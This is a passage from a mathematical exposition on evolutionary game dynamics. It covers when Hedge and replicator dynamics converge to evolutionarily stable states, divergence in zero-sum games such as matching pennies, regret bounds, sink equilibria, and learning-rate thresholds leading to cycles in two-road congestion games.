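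Others had already answered the question for a single population with linear payoffs, though without a published proof. *Evolutionary Stability and Dynamic Stability in a Class of Evolutionary Normal Form Games* (Weissing, 1991) states that an ESS is stable in discrete time if selection is "weak enough". The chapter's references list an unpublished manuscript by Weissing on this, and Avramopoulos reports that the proof never appeared. Hofbauer's lecture slides, *Game Dynamics*, state the same theorem for the linear update with small constant steps.

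The statement is correct, and it also holds for Hedge and for several populations, as long as payoffs are linear in the state. The proof compares the gain with the cost. Let $m$ be the total mass at $X$ of the strategies that earn strictly less at $X^*$ than those in use there. The main step is to show that for some $\kappa > 0$ and all $X$ near $X^*$,

$$(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) \;\ge\; \kappa\,\bigl(|X - X^*|^2 + m\bigr) .$$

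To see this, write $X = X^* + \varepsilon(Y - X^*)$, where $Y$ is the point at which the ray from $X^*$ through $X$ leaves the state space. The function $B(\varepsilon) = (X^* - Y)\cdot F(X)$ is linear in $\varepsilon$. Because $X^*$ is a Nash equilibrium, $B(0)$ is at least a constant times the mass that $Y$ puts on the strictly worse strategies. The ESS condition makes $B(b)$ positive for every $Y$ at some small fixed $b > 0$. Since the possible $Y$ form a closed and bounded set, $B(b) \ge \beta$ for some $\beta > 0$ independent of $Y$. By linearity, $B(\varepsilon) \ge B(0)/2 + \varepsilon\beta/b$ when $\varepsilon \le b/2$. Multiplying by $\varepsilon$ gives the inequality.

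Beyond its first-order effect, a Hedge step raises relative entropy by at most a constant times $\alpha^2$ times the variance of payoffs within the populations. Within each population, strategies that are best replies at $X^*$ have payoffs at $X$ that differ by at most a multiple of $|X - X^*|$, and all other strategies have total mass $m$. This increase is therefore at most $K\alpha^2(|X - X^*|^2 + m)$ for some constant $K$, and relative entropy falls at every nearby state whenever $\alpha < \kappa/K$. The same comparison works for the linear update.

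The inequality also holds at every regular ESS if the payoffs are continuously differentiable. Taylor and Jonker pointed out that nearly every payoff function has only regular ESSs, so a constant rate fails only in borderline cases.

The permitted rate can be very small, however. Taylor and Jonker's own example is rock–paper–scissors with a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie $-\varepsilon$. The centre is an ESS for every $\varepsilon > 0$, since $(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) = \varepsilon\,|X - X^*|^2$. Near the centre, the replicator equation rotates deviations while slowly shrinking them, which corresponds to the eigenvalues

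$$\lambda = -\frac{\varepsilon}{3} \pm \frac{i}{\sqrt 3} .$$

At a fixed point with every strategy in use, Hedge replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda$ by the multiplier $1 + \alpha\lambda$. Its squared modulus is $1 + 2\alpha\,\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda + \alpha^2|\lambda|^2$, so the fixed point is stable if $\alpha < -2\,\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda/|\lambda|^2$ for every eigenvalue. Here the upper limit on $\alpha$ is $6\varepsilon/(3 + \varepsilon^2)$, about 0.2 when a tie gives a payoff of $-0.1$. Geometrically, a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle, and the pull towards the centre has to offset this outward movement.

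For the linear update, the limit is $2\varepsilon/(1 + \varepsilon^2)$, which is at most 1. Taylor and Jonker's difference equation has $\alpha = 1$, so they found that the centre is not strictly stable for any $\varepsilon$. Weissing noted that rescaling or shifting the payoffs, which changes the linear update's effective learning rate, can make any ESS of such a game either stable or unstable.

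The table compares the rates at which the entropy bound guarantees convergence from every start with all strategies present and the rates at which linearisation gives stability near the ESS:

| ESS | Entropy bound | Linearisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk–Dove, one population | below 4 | below 4 |
| Two towns and a bridge | below 2.67 | below 3 |
| Rock–paper–scissors, a tie costs 0.1 | below 0.133 | below 0.199 |

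### An ESS that repels at every constant rate

If payoffs are nonlinear, no constant rate may be small enough. The following counterexample is a new calculation rather than a published result, but a reader can check each step by hand. Let $A$ be the payoff matrix of standard rock–paper–scissors, let $X^*$ be the centre, and add a small penalty for strategies that are more common than at the centre:

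$$F(X) = AX - |X - X^*|^2\,(X - X^*) .$$

Write $z = X - X^*$. In the standard game, one player's win is the other's loss, so $z \cdot Az = 0$, and $AX^* = 0$. Only the penalty remains in the ESS condition:

$$(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) = -z\cdot Az + |z|^2\, z \cdot z = |z|^4 .$$

This is positive everywhere except at the centre, so the centre is a global ESS. Under the replicator equation, every orbit that starts with all three strategies present converges to the centre.

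The penalty is of third order in $z$, so it does not affect the linearisation. The eigenvalues are those of standard rock–paper–scissors, $\pm i/\sqrt 3$, and the multipliers of Hedge are

$$1 \pm \frac{i\alpha}{\sqrt 3}, \qquad \text{with modulus } \sqrt{1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{3}} > 1 .$$

The centre therefore repels nearby states at every constant learning rate. The ESS is not regular, because $z\cdot DF(X^*)\,z$ is zero rather than negative. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a small deviation grows slowly, taking about 416 rounds to double.

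Relative entropy shows where the orbits go instead. Close to the centre, the payoff variance is about $|z|^2$, so one update changes relative entropy by roughly

$$-\alpha\,|z|^4 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,|z|^2 .$$

The loss is larger than the gain when $|z|$ is below $\sqrt{\alpha/2}$ and smaller above it. For small $\alpha$, orbits from both sides approach a loop of about this radius. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the radius is 0.07, and each strategy's share keeps moving between roughly 28% and 39%. Hofbauer describes a similar loop, with a radius proportional to the square root of the step size, for a more sophisticated imitation rule in two-population games.

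### Constant rates that come close and shrinking rates that arrive

At a small constant rate, Hedge always gets close to an ESS, even one that repels. Let $r$ be small enough that every state with $RE(X^*, X) \le r$ satisfies the ESS inequality, and let $0 < \varepsilon < r$. Where the relative entropy is between $\varepsilon$ and $r$, $(X^* - X)\cdot F(X)$ has a positive minimum $\delta$. Let $C$ be the maximum of $\sum_i \omega_i R_i^2/8$.

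If $\alpha \le \delta/(2C)$, every update from one of these states lowers relative entropy by at least $\alpha\delta/2$. If an orbit starts in this region, its relative entropy falls below $\varepsilon$ within about $2r/(\alpha\delta)$ rounds. From there, a single update can raise it by at most $\alpha^2 C$, so for small $\alpha$ it never exceeds $\varepsilon + \alpha^2 C$ again.

Avramopoulos gives a corresponding argument for the linear update and expects that a constant learning rate can approximate an ESS to any precision in practice. The counterexample is consistent with this, but making the loop ten times smaller requires a learning rate a hundred times smaller.

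Exact convergence requires a rate that shrinks over time, but not too fast. Suppose the rate in round $t$ is $a/\sqrt t$ for a small constant $a$. These rates tend to zero, so the argument above eventually applies for every $\varepsilon$. Their sum is infinite, so the orbit has enough time to get below each $\varepsilon$. Every orbit that starts near the ESS therefore converges to it, and the rates can be set without knowing where the ESS is. Any schedule whose rates tend to zero and have an infinite sum works if the rates are small enough from the start.

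Convergence can still be very slow. In the counterexample, the rate that lowers relative entropy most in a given round is about $|z|^2$. Even with this rate in every round, which requires knowing $X^*$, the population needs about 150 million rounds to come within 0.01 of the centre.

### Attractors that are not evolutionarily stable

The converse also fails: a state can attract all nearby orbits without being an ESS. Zeeman's standard example is a single population with three strategies and these payoffs, which Chen and colleagues also discuss:

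| Payoff to the row strategy | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Every strategy earns 2/3 at the centre, so the centre is a Nash equilibrium. The eigenvalues of the replicator equation there are $(-1 \pm i\sqrt 2)/3$, whose real part is negative, so nearby orbits spiral in. Hedge also converges to the centre from nearby points for every $\alpha < 2$, because its multipliers there have modulus below 1. At $\alpha = 1$, the deviation from the centre shrinks by about 18% per round on average.

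To test for an ESS, let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts by which the shares of strategies 1 and 2 exceed one third. Then

$$(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) = 8v^2 - 5u^2 ,$$

which is negative if, for example, strategy 1 gains share from strategy 3 while strategy 2 stays at one third. A group that plays only strategy 1 does as well as the incumbents at the centre, and better than they do once its members meet each other.

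But its success doesn't last, Zeeman explains, because more players of strategy 1 also help strategy 3 to grow, which removes strategy 1's advantage. Strategy 2 then does well against strategy 3, and strategy 1 does well against strategy 2. The state follows an elongated spiral around the centre. Relative entropy falls over a full turn but rises along parts of it, whereas an ESS would require it to fall throughout.

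The game has a second attractor, so the outcome depends on the starting point. If everyone plays strategy 1, the other two strategies would earn −3 and −1 instead of 0, so this pure state is a strict equilibrium and an ESS. This alone proves that the centre is not an ESS, because in a single population with linear payoffs, an ESS with every strategy in use would attract every orbit that starts with all strategies present.

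Taylor and Jonker had earlier found attractors of this kind in a game with an adjustable payoff. They interpreted the difference between such an attractor and an ESS in terms of sharing, since an ESS also resists deviating groups whose members share their payoffs. In their example, a deviating group that mixes strategies 1 and 2 earns more on average than the incumbents, but its members who play strategy 1 earn less. The group could keep growing in its original proportions only if its members shared their payoffs. Without sharing, strategy 2 takes over within the group, the population moves sideways, and it eventually spirals back to the equilibrium.

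They concluded that dynamic stability is the right criterion if strategies cannot share payoffs, but expected biologists to keep using the ESS because it is easier to check and does not require an assumption about how payoffs turn into growth. They added that regular ESSs and strictly stable states of the replicator equation coincide in games with two strategies and one population.

For cycles, as for points, evolutionary stability is sufficient but not necessary for attracting nearby orbits of the replicator equation. *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics* (Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) defines an evolutionarily stable cycle by averaging payoffs over one period. It proves that every such cycle attracts nearby orbits and gives an example of an attracting cycle that does not satisfy the definition.

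## What does Hedge do near a mixed equilibrium that is not evolutionarily stable?

In Zeeman's game, a single population can settle at a mixed equilibrium that is not an ESS. But when members of each population meet only members of other populations, every mixed equilibrium is unstable under Hedge at every learning rate, apart from borderline cases. The state may spiral outwards, as in matching pennies, or the populations may take opposite roles, as in Hawk–Dove.

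### Matching pennies

In matching pennies with stakes of 1, let $x$ and $y$ be the shares of populations 1 and 2 that play heads. Population 1 wins when the coins match, so heads earns $2y - 1$ in population 1 and $1 - 2x$ in population 2. In each population, tails earns the negative of what heads earns. The only Nash equilibrium is the even split, $x = y = 1/2$.

Let $p = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and $q = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$ be the log ratios of heads to tails. Hedge adds $\alpha$ times the payoff difference to each:

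$$\hat p = p + 2\alpha(2y - 1), \qquad \hat q = q - 2\alpha(2x - 1) .$$

Close to the even split, $p \approx 4(x - \tfrac12)$ and $q \approx 4(y - \tfrac12)$. If $u$ and $v$ are the amounts by which the shares of heads exceed one half, then to first order

$$\hat u = u + \alpha v, \qquad \hat v = v - \alpha u .$$

The multipliers are $1 \pm i\alpha$. Their modulus, $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$, is greater than 1 for every $\alpha > 0$, so the even split repels nearby states. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a turn around the equilibrium takes about 63 rounds, and the deviation grows by 37% per turn. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a turn takes 628 rounds, and the deviation grows by about 3%.

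Under the replicator equation, the eigenvalues are $\pm i$ and the orbits are closed loops. Relative entropy stays constant on each loop because $(X^* - X)\cdot F(X)$ is zero at every state. For Hedge, the same term drops out of the formula for the change in relative entropy, leaving only the increase caused by the discrete step. Relative entropy therefore rises in every round, however far the state is from the equilibrium.

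Shrinking the learning rate made Hedge converge to an ESS, but it doesn't make Hedge converge here, because no positive rate lowers relative entropy. Smaller rates only limit how far the populations drift. By Hoeffding's lemma, relative entropy rises by at most $\alpha^2$ per round at learning rate $\alpha$, so with rates $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$ the total rise is finite and the populations keep circling at a limited distance from the equilibrium. With rates proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the squares of the rates have an infinite sum and the orbit drifts to the boundary.

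### Hawk–Dove with two populations

In two-population Hawk–Dove, let $x$ and $y$ be the shares of hawks, and define $p$ and $q$ as before. Hawks in population 1 earn $1 - 2y$ more than doves, so

$$\hat p = p + \alpha(1 - 2y), \qquad \hat q = q + \alpha(1 - 2x) .$$

Near the even split, each step of Hedge multiplies a deviation by about $1 - \alpha/2$ if both populations deviate in the same direction, and by about $1 + \alpha/2$ if they deviate in opposite directions. For $\alpha < 4$ the equilibrium is therefore a saddle, which attracts along one line and repels in other directions.

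Subtracting the two equations shows what happens far from the equilibrium:

$$\hat p - \hat q = (p - q) + 2\alpha(x - y) .$$

If population 1 has more hawks, the gap $p - q$ grows in every round, so population 2 never overtakes population 1. The gap could level off only if both populations stayed close to all hawks or both stayed close to all doves, which doesn't happen because hawks decline in both populations when they are common and increase in both when they are rare. Eventually population 1 has more than 50% hawks and population 2 has less, and from then on both move further from 50% in every round.

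So at any learning rate, if two mixed populations start with different shares of hawks, the one with more hawks approaches all hawks and the other approaches none. Starting from 51% and 49% with $\alpha = 0.1$, the shares reach 99% and 1% after about 110 rounds. The two populations behave like a single population only if they start with exactly equal shares, in which case they converge to the even split for $\alpha < 4$.

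### Why the instability is general

In both games, the multipliers average to 1. This is true of every mixed equilibrium if no population affects its own payoffs. With the log ratios between the strategies in use as coordinates, a population's update adds payoff differences that do not depend on its own log ratios. Every diagonal entry of the matrix of derivatives is therefore exactly 1. The multipliers are the eigenvalues of this matrix, and their average equals the average of the diagonal entries.

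The multipliers average 1, so either they all equal 1 or at least one has a modulus above 1. If one does, the equilibrium is unstable at every learning rate. They all equal 1 when, for example, only one population is mixed. Every other mixture of the same strategies is then a fixed point too, so the equilibrium cannot attract all nearby states.

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that only strict Nash equilibria can be asymptotically stable under a much larger class of continuous-time rules, called "follow the regularised leader". Under these rules, each player maximises total past payoff minus a penalty, which is based on entropy in the case of the replicator equation. The result covers games with finitely many players and strategies, and assumes that at each equilibrium every unused strategy earns strictly less than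 those in use, which is true in almost all games.

Their proof tracks a region of starting points in the space of total payoffs. The region changes shape as it moves but keeps its volume, again because players do not affect their own payoffs. If a fully mixed equilibrium were asymptotically stable, a region around it would have to shrink towards a point, which is impossible if its volume stays constant. For partly mixed equilibria, the proof reduces the game to the strategies in use. The theorem is the dynamic counterpart of Selten's result that such games have no mixed ESS. A mixed equilibrium can still be Lyapunov-stable, as in matching pennies under the replicator equation. The theorem does not apply to the two towns that share a bridge, because drivers there slow down others from their own town.

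Hedge's discrete steps do not preserve volume. In matching pennies, one update multiplies a small area in the $(p, q)$ plane by $1 + 16\alpha^2 x(1-x)y(1-y)$, which is always above 1. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) studies these volume changes in zero-sum and coordination games. In zero-sum games, the expansion comes with a form of chaos in which tiny differences between starting points grow.

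### Zero-sum games

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side wins what the other loses. Let $A$ contain the payoffs to player 1 in any two-player zero-sum game, and let $(x^*, y^*)$ be an equilibrium. Then

$$(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) = x^* \cdot Ay \;-\; x \cdot Ay^* .$$

If the equilibrium uses every strategy, both terms equal player 1's equilibrium payoff for all $x$ and $y$, so their difference is zero. Each Hedge update then raises relative entropy by exactly $RE(X, \hat X)$.

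Because relative entropy from $X^*$ never falls, an orbit at a constant learning rate that starts away from equilibrium with every strategy present must approach the boundary. Suppose instead that it has a limit point $L$ that also uses every strategy. Relative entropy from $X^*$ must level off at its value at $L$, so an update from $L$ cannot raise it. $L$ is therefore a fixed point and hence a Nash equilibrium. But then relative entropy from $L$ never falls either, so the orbit cannot come arbitrarily close to $L$, which contradicts $L$ being a limit point.

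Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this drift occurs and extended the result to players with different or decreasing learning rates, to a linearised update and to networks of zero-sum games. If no equilibrium uses every strategy, the state first approaches the smallest subgame that contains all equilibria, and play within that subgame again moves away from equilibrium. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently found that if there is a fully mixed equilibrium, Hedge converges to the boundary with any constant learning rate.

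Akin and Losert (1984) had already contrasted discrete and continuous time in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-sum games*, which studies single populations where two opponents' payoffs always add up to zero, as in rock–paper–scissors. The continuous version is a Hamiltonian system and conserves a quantity, as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy. They argue that such systems are a poor choice unless the conservation law is essential to the theory, since small changes to the model usually destroy that law. They prefer discrete time for gene conversion, the biological application they discuss.

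Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, completed the analysis of the continuous-time dynamics for these single populations. If some equilibrium uses every strategy, almost every orbit of the replicator equation returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Otherwise, every strategy that no equilibrium uses dies out.

### An incorrect convergence proof

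Avramopoulos's 2014 paper on monotropic games claims the opposite for the linear update, but matching pennies is a counterexample. A game is monotropic if it has a unique Nash equilibrium $X^*$ and $(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) \ge 0$ at every state. This is the inequality for a global ESS with ≥ in place of >, so zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, such as matching pennies, qualify. According to the paper's main theorem, the linear update lowers relative entropy in each round and converges at every permitted learning rate in every monotropic game. But in matching pennies the linear update has the same multipliers $1 \pm i\alpha$ as Hedge, so it moves away from the equilibrium.

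The mistake is in the second part of the paper's Lemma 2. For one population of mass 1, let $G_j$ again be the growth factor of strategy $j$ under the linear update. The paper first shows correctly that the average growth factor, weighted by $X^*$, is at least 1. The lemma then concludes that the average reciprocal is below 1:

$$\sum_j X^*_j G_j \ge 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_j X^*_j \,\frac{1}{G_j} < 1 .$$

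This contradicts the inequality between the arithmetic and harmonic means, according to which

$$\sum_j X^*_j \,\frac{1}{G_j} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sum_j X^*_j G_j} .$$

If the average growth factor is exactly 1, as it is at every state in standard rock–paper–scissors, the average reciprocal is at least 1. With 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors and $\alpha = 0.4$, the growth factors are 1, 1.1 and 0.9. They average 1, their reciprocals average 1.0067, and relative entropy rises by 0.0034.

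The lemma's proof writes the difference between two averages as a sum of fractions with denominators below 1, then drops the denominators, assuming this lowers the sum. But dropping the denominator lowers a positive fraction and raises a negative one. If the inequality is strict near $X^*$, then $X^*$ is an ESS and Avramopoulos's 2016 theorem applies instead.

### Regret and time averages

Although play moves away from the equilibrium in matching pennies, its average over time approaches it. Adding up the updates of $p$ over $T$ rounds gives an exact formula for $\bar y$, the average share of heads in population 2:

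$$\bar y - \frac12 = \frac{p_T - p_0}{4\alpha T} .$$

Under the replicator equation, $p$ stays bounded, so the corresponding error shrinks like $1/T$. Under Hedge, the swings in $p$ keep growing, but each turn takes longer as the orbit moves outward. At a constant learning rate, $p$ therefore grows only like $\sqrt T$, and the error still goes to zero.

For other zero-sum games, the standard argument uses regret. A player's regret after $T$ rounds is the total payoff of the best single strategy in hindsight minus the total payoff the player received:

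$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_j \sum_{t=1}^{T} F^i_j(X_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} X^i_t \cdot F^i(X_t) .$$

The relative-entropy formula also bounds regret. Apply it to one player, with the pure strategy $j$ in place of the equilibrium. In each round, relative entropy falls by at least $\alpha$ times the amount by which $j$ out-earned the player, minus $\alpha^2R^2/8$, where $R$ is the largest payoff spread. Relative entropy starts at $\ln(1/X_j)$ and cannot fall below zero. If every strategy starts with a share of at least $\delta$, then

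$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)}{T} \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha T} + \frac{\alpha R^2}{8} .$$

This is the guarantee that Freund and Schapire's gambler has. With a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, average regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

Now suppose both players in a zero-sum game have average regrets of at most $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be their average strategies. If player 1's average payoff was $g$, low regret means

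$$\max_x\, x\cdot A\bar y \;\le\; g + r_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_y\, \bar x\cdot Ay \;\ge\; g - r_2 .$$

Subtracting removes $g$ and shows that the best payoff player 1 could get against $\bar y$ is at most $r_1 + r_2$ above the worst payoff player 2 could impose on $\bar x$. So if the players used $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, neither could gain more than $r_1 + r_2$ by deviating. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) credits Freund and Schapire with the result that average play is an approximate equilibrium.

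Suppose that in matching pennies every strategy starts with a share of at least 25%, and both players use $\alpha = 0.0167$ for 10,000 rounds. Then each player's average regret is at most 0.0167, and each player's average share of heads is within 1.7 percentage points of 50%.

Subtracting the inequalities removes $g$ only because one player's gain is the other's loss. In other games, low regret implies only that the joint distribution of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions of possibly correlated choices from which no player would gain by committing to one strategy in advance. Flokas and colleagues point out that such a distribution may consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies, which always earn less than some alternative.

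*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that coarse correlated and Nash equilibria coincide in two-player zero-sum games, which is true of each player's average strategy but not of the joint distribution. For example, if two players cycle through rock, paper and scissors in step, they always tie and have no regret after each full cycle. Each plays the equilibrium strategy on average, but their choices are perfectly correlated.

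Whether a time average is a useful prediction depends on the purpose. A programmer who wants to solve a game can average the strategies afterwards, but a biologist who samples a population once can predict little about the sample from the average. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) also stress this limitation in *Disc Game Dynamics*. Bailey and Piliouras object to describing Hedge as "converging to equilibrium" in zero-sum games, since its actual play moves away from equilibrium.

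### Cycles and sink equilibria as predictions

If the state does not settle at a fixed point, a prediction has to be a set of states. The most general candidate uses chain recurrence, which Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, explain in terms of rounding errors. Two states belong to the same chain-recurrent component if one can get from each to the other by following the dynamics with occasional jumps, no matter how small the jumps must be. Charles Conley proved that every orbit of a dynamical system on a closed and bounded space converges to such a component.

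In matching pennies under the replicator equation, small jumps can move the state from any loop to the next, so the whole state space is one component and the prediction rules out no states. Under Hedge at a constant rate, small jumps cannot offset the steady rise in relative entropy. This leaves two components, the even split and the boundary, and only the boundary attracts.

Sink equilibria are much easier to compute. They are found from a graph whose nodes are the combinations of pure strategies, one for each player, with an arrow wherever a single player would gain by switching. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations in which the arrows lead from each one to every other and none leads out. In Hawk–Dove, each of the two combinations with one hawk and one dove is a sink equilibrium by itself. In matching pennies, the arrows form a cycle through all four combinations, which together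 make up a single sink equilibrium.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested in 2019 that sink equilibria could represent the attractors of the replicator equation. Every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, but *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) showed that the two do not always match exactly. One of its counterexamples contains a two-by-two subgame with the same arrows as Hawk–Dove. The sink equilibrium includes the counterparts of dove–dove, hawk–dove and dove–hawk, but not hawk–hawk. Starting near dove–dove, both players can shift towards hawk at the same time and reach the even split, where a quarter of meetings are hawk–hawk. The arrows don't show this path because each one changes only one player's strategy.

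Payoff sizes can settle what the arrows leave open. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, consider a set $H$ of pure combinations that no profitable or payoff-neutral switch leaves. They prove that the states using only combinations in $H$ form an attractor of the replicator equation if

$$(a - b)\cdot F(b) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } b \in H \text{ and every } a \notin H .$$

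The left-hand side is the sum of what each player would gain at $b$ by switching alone to the strategy that $a$ prescribes. The definition of an ESS uses the same kind of sum.

A version of Lloyd Shapley's 1964 game passes this test. It has three strategies arranged in a circle. Player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2, 0 for being one step behind and −1 for being one step ahead. Player 2 earns 1 for being one step ahead of player 1, 0 for matching and −1 for being one step behind. Player 2 keeps moving ahead and player 1 keeps catching up, so play cycles through six combinations. Both players earn −1 at the other three. Small deviations from the even mixture grow by about 5% per round under Hedge with $\alpha = 0.1$. Cycling is better for the players than equilibrium, because their payoffs add up to 1 at every combination on the cycle and 0 at the even mixture.

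Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, proved that every cycle that is a sink equilibrium is an attractor of the replicator equation, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. For other cycles, they give a stability test that runs in polynomial time. The same cycles are also stable when players move towards their current best reply instead of following the replicator equation.

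These results are for continuous time and do not always carry over to Hedge. Abbadi and colleagues prove that if the arrows lead from every combination to every other, no set smaller than the whole state space is an attractor. Matching pennies meets this condition, but under Hedge with any constant learning rate, the boundary of the state space attracts every orbit that does not start at the even split.

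## How does the learning rate decide the outcome in congestion games?

In a congestion game, the strategies are routes, and the travel time on each road depends on how much traffic it carries. Every driver who switches to a faster route lowers the same function of the traffic, called the potential. At low learning rates, Hedge lowers the potential in every round and settles at a Nash equilibrium. At high rates, drivers overreact to the latest delays, and traffic can cycle or become chaotic, even with two roads and a single equilibrium that is a global ESS.

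### One function for all drivers

Let $c_e(z)$ be the cost of road $e$ when it carries traffic $z$. A driver pays the costs of all the roads on the chosen route, and the payoff is minus that total. The potential is

$$\Phi(X) = \sum_e \int_0^{\ell_e(X)} c_e(z)\,dz ,$$

where $\ell_e(X)$ is the traffic on road $e$ from all populations. If a small amount $\varepsilon$ of traffic moves from one route to another, $\Phi$ changes by about $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the two routes' costs. The payoffs are therefore the gradient of $-\Phi$, so every congestion game is a potential game. If no road gets cheaper as traffic grows, $\Phi$ is convex and its minima are exactly the Nash equilibria. For finitely many players, a sum over the users of each road replaces the integral.

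The running example here has one population of mass 1 and two parallel roads. If a share $x$ takes road 1, the costs are $x$ on road 1 and $10(1-x)$ on road 2, so the same traffic causes ten times the delay on road 2. The potential and its slope are

$$\Phi(x) = \tfrac12 x^2 + 5(1-x)^2, \qquad \Phi'(x) = 11x - 10 .$$

Hedge has three fixed points, at $x = 0$, $10/11$ and $1$. At $x = 0$, everyone takes road 2 at a cost of 10, while road 1 has cost 0. At $x = 1$, everyone takes road 1 at a cost of 1, while road 2 has cost 0. Only $x = 10/11$ is a Nash equilibrium, where both roads have cost $10/11 \approx 0.909$. It is also a global ESS, since $(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) = 11\,(x - \tfrac{10}{11})^2$.

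### Why small steps converge

Taking the logarithm of the Hedge update, multiplying it by $\hat X - X$ and summing removes the normalising terms, because no population's mass changes. What remains is

$$\alpha\,F(X)\cdot(\hat X - X) = RE(\hat X, X) + RE(X, \hat X) .$$

By Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on relative entropy, the right-hand side is at least $|\hat X - X|^2/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the mass of the largest population. At the current costs, then, a Hedge step always shifts traffic in a direction that saves money. But the costs change as the traffic moves. If the curvature of $\Phi$ is at most $L$ in every direction, the two effects combine to

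$$\Phi(\hat X) - \Phi(X) \;\le\; -\left(\frac{1}{\alpha\,\omega} - \frac{L}{2}\right)|\hat X - X|^2 .$$

For $\alpha < 2/(L\omega)$, the potential falls in every round unless the state is a fixed point. The potential is bounded below, so the steps shrink to zero and every limit point of the orbit is a fixed point. If the fixed points are isolated, the orbit converges to one of them, which is a Nash equilibrium if every route was in use at the start. On the two roads $L = 10$, which guarantees convergence for $\alpha < 0.2$, although the true threshold is eleven times higher.

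Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2015), in *Online Learning of Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, studied learning rates that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. With these rates and a continuum of drivers, Hedge converges to the set of Nash equilibria without anyone needing to know the curvature of the potential in advance.

With finitely many drivers the potential is usually not convex, and it can have saddle points. In two-population Hawk–Dove with shares $x$ and $y$ of hawks, for example, the hawks' advantages $1 - 2y$ and $1 - 2x$ are the slopes of

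$$P(x, y) = x + y - 2xy ,$$

which equals 1 at both strict equilibria and 1/2 at the even split. From the even split, $P$ rises if the populations move in opposite directions and falls if they move in the same direction.

The descent argument doesn't rule out convergence to such a saddle, but almost no starting points lead there. Near a saddle, the states that converge to it form a set of lower dimension. At small rates the update is invertible, so the starting points that ever land in that set have zero volume. In Hawk–Dove, these starting points are the states with $x = y$. Panageas, Piliouras and Wang (2019) made this argument for the linear update in *Multiplicative Weights Updates as a distributed constrained optimization algorithm*. For small enough steps, almost every starting point leads to a state that satisfies the second-order conditions for a local maximum of $P$.

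In *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in game-theoretic terms. At small learning rates, play approaches what they call weakly stable equilibria. There, a player who randomises stays indifferent even if another randomising player settles on any one of the strategies that other player was using. When the costs of the roads are drawn at random, the weakly stable equilibria are pure with probability one, so the drivers end up dividing the roads among themselves instead of randomising.

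### From equilibrium to cycles

On the two roads, let $p = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ be the log ratio of traffic on road 1 to traffic on road 2. Hedge adds the learning rate times the cost difference:

$$\hat p = p + \alpha\,(10 - 11x) .$$

Near equilibrium, a deviation $u$ in the share $x$ corresponds to a deviation of $12.1u$ in $p$, and the update subtracts $11\alpha u$ from it. The new deviation is therefore

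$$\hat u = \left(1 - \tfrac{10}{11}\alpha\right) u .$$

For $\alpha$ below 1.1, the population approaches the equilibrium from one side. Between 1.1 and 2.2 it overshoots in every round, but by less each time. Above 2.2 the overshoots grow.

For roads with costs $s_1 x$ and $s_2(1-x)$, the equilibrium share is $b = s_2/(s_1+s_2)$, and the behaviour depends only on $b$ and on the combined parameter $a = \alpha(s_1+s_2)$. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, give the general threshold: the equilibrium repels nearby states if

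$$a > \frac{2}{b(1-b)} , \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \alpha > 2\left(\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2}\right) .$$

Below the threshold, the equilibrium attracts every state in which both roads carry traffic. In the example, $a = 11\alpha$ and $b = 10/11$, so the threshold is $a = 24.2$, or $\alpha = 2.2$.

Just above the threshold, the population alternates between two states. At $\alpha = 2.5$ the shares on road 1 are 85.5% and 96.3%. In the first state, road 1 costs 0.86 and road 2 costs 1.45, so some drivers move to road 1. Road 1 then costs 0.96 and road 2 only 0.37, so they move back. Near $\alpha = 2.8$ this cycle becomes unstable too, and a cycle of four rounds replaces it. As $\alpha$ rises further, cycles of eight and sixteen rounds follow at smaller and smaller intervals, a sequence known as period doubling.

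With an even split, where both roads have the same slope, the period doubles only once, at $a = 8$. Chotibut and colleagues show that above this value a two-round cycle attracts all but countably many starting points, however high the rate. If the slopes differ, a high enough rate always produces a cycle of three rounds.

### A cycle of three rounds

On the two example roads, cycles of three rounds first appear near $\alpha = 3.48$. At $\alpha = 5$, one of them looks like this:

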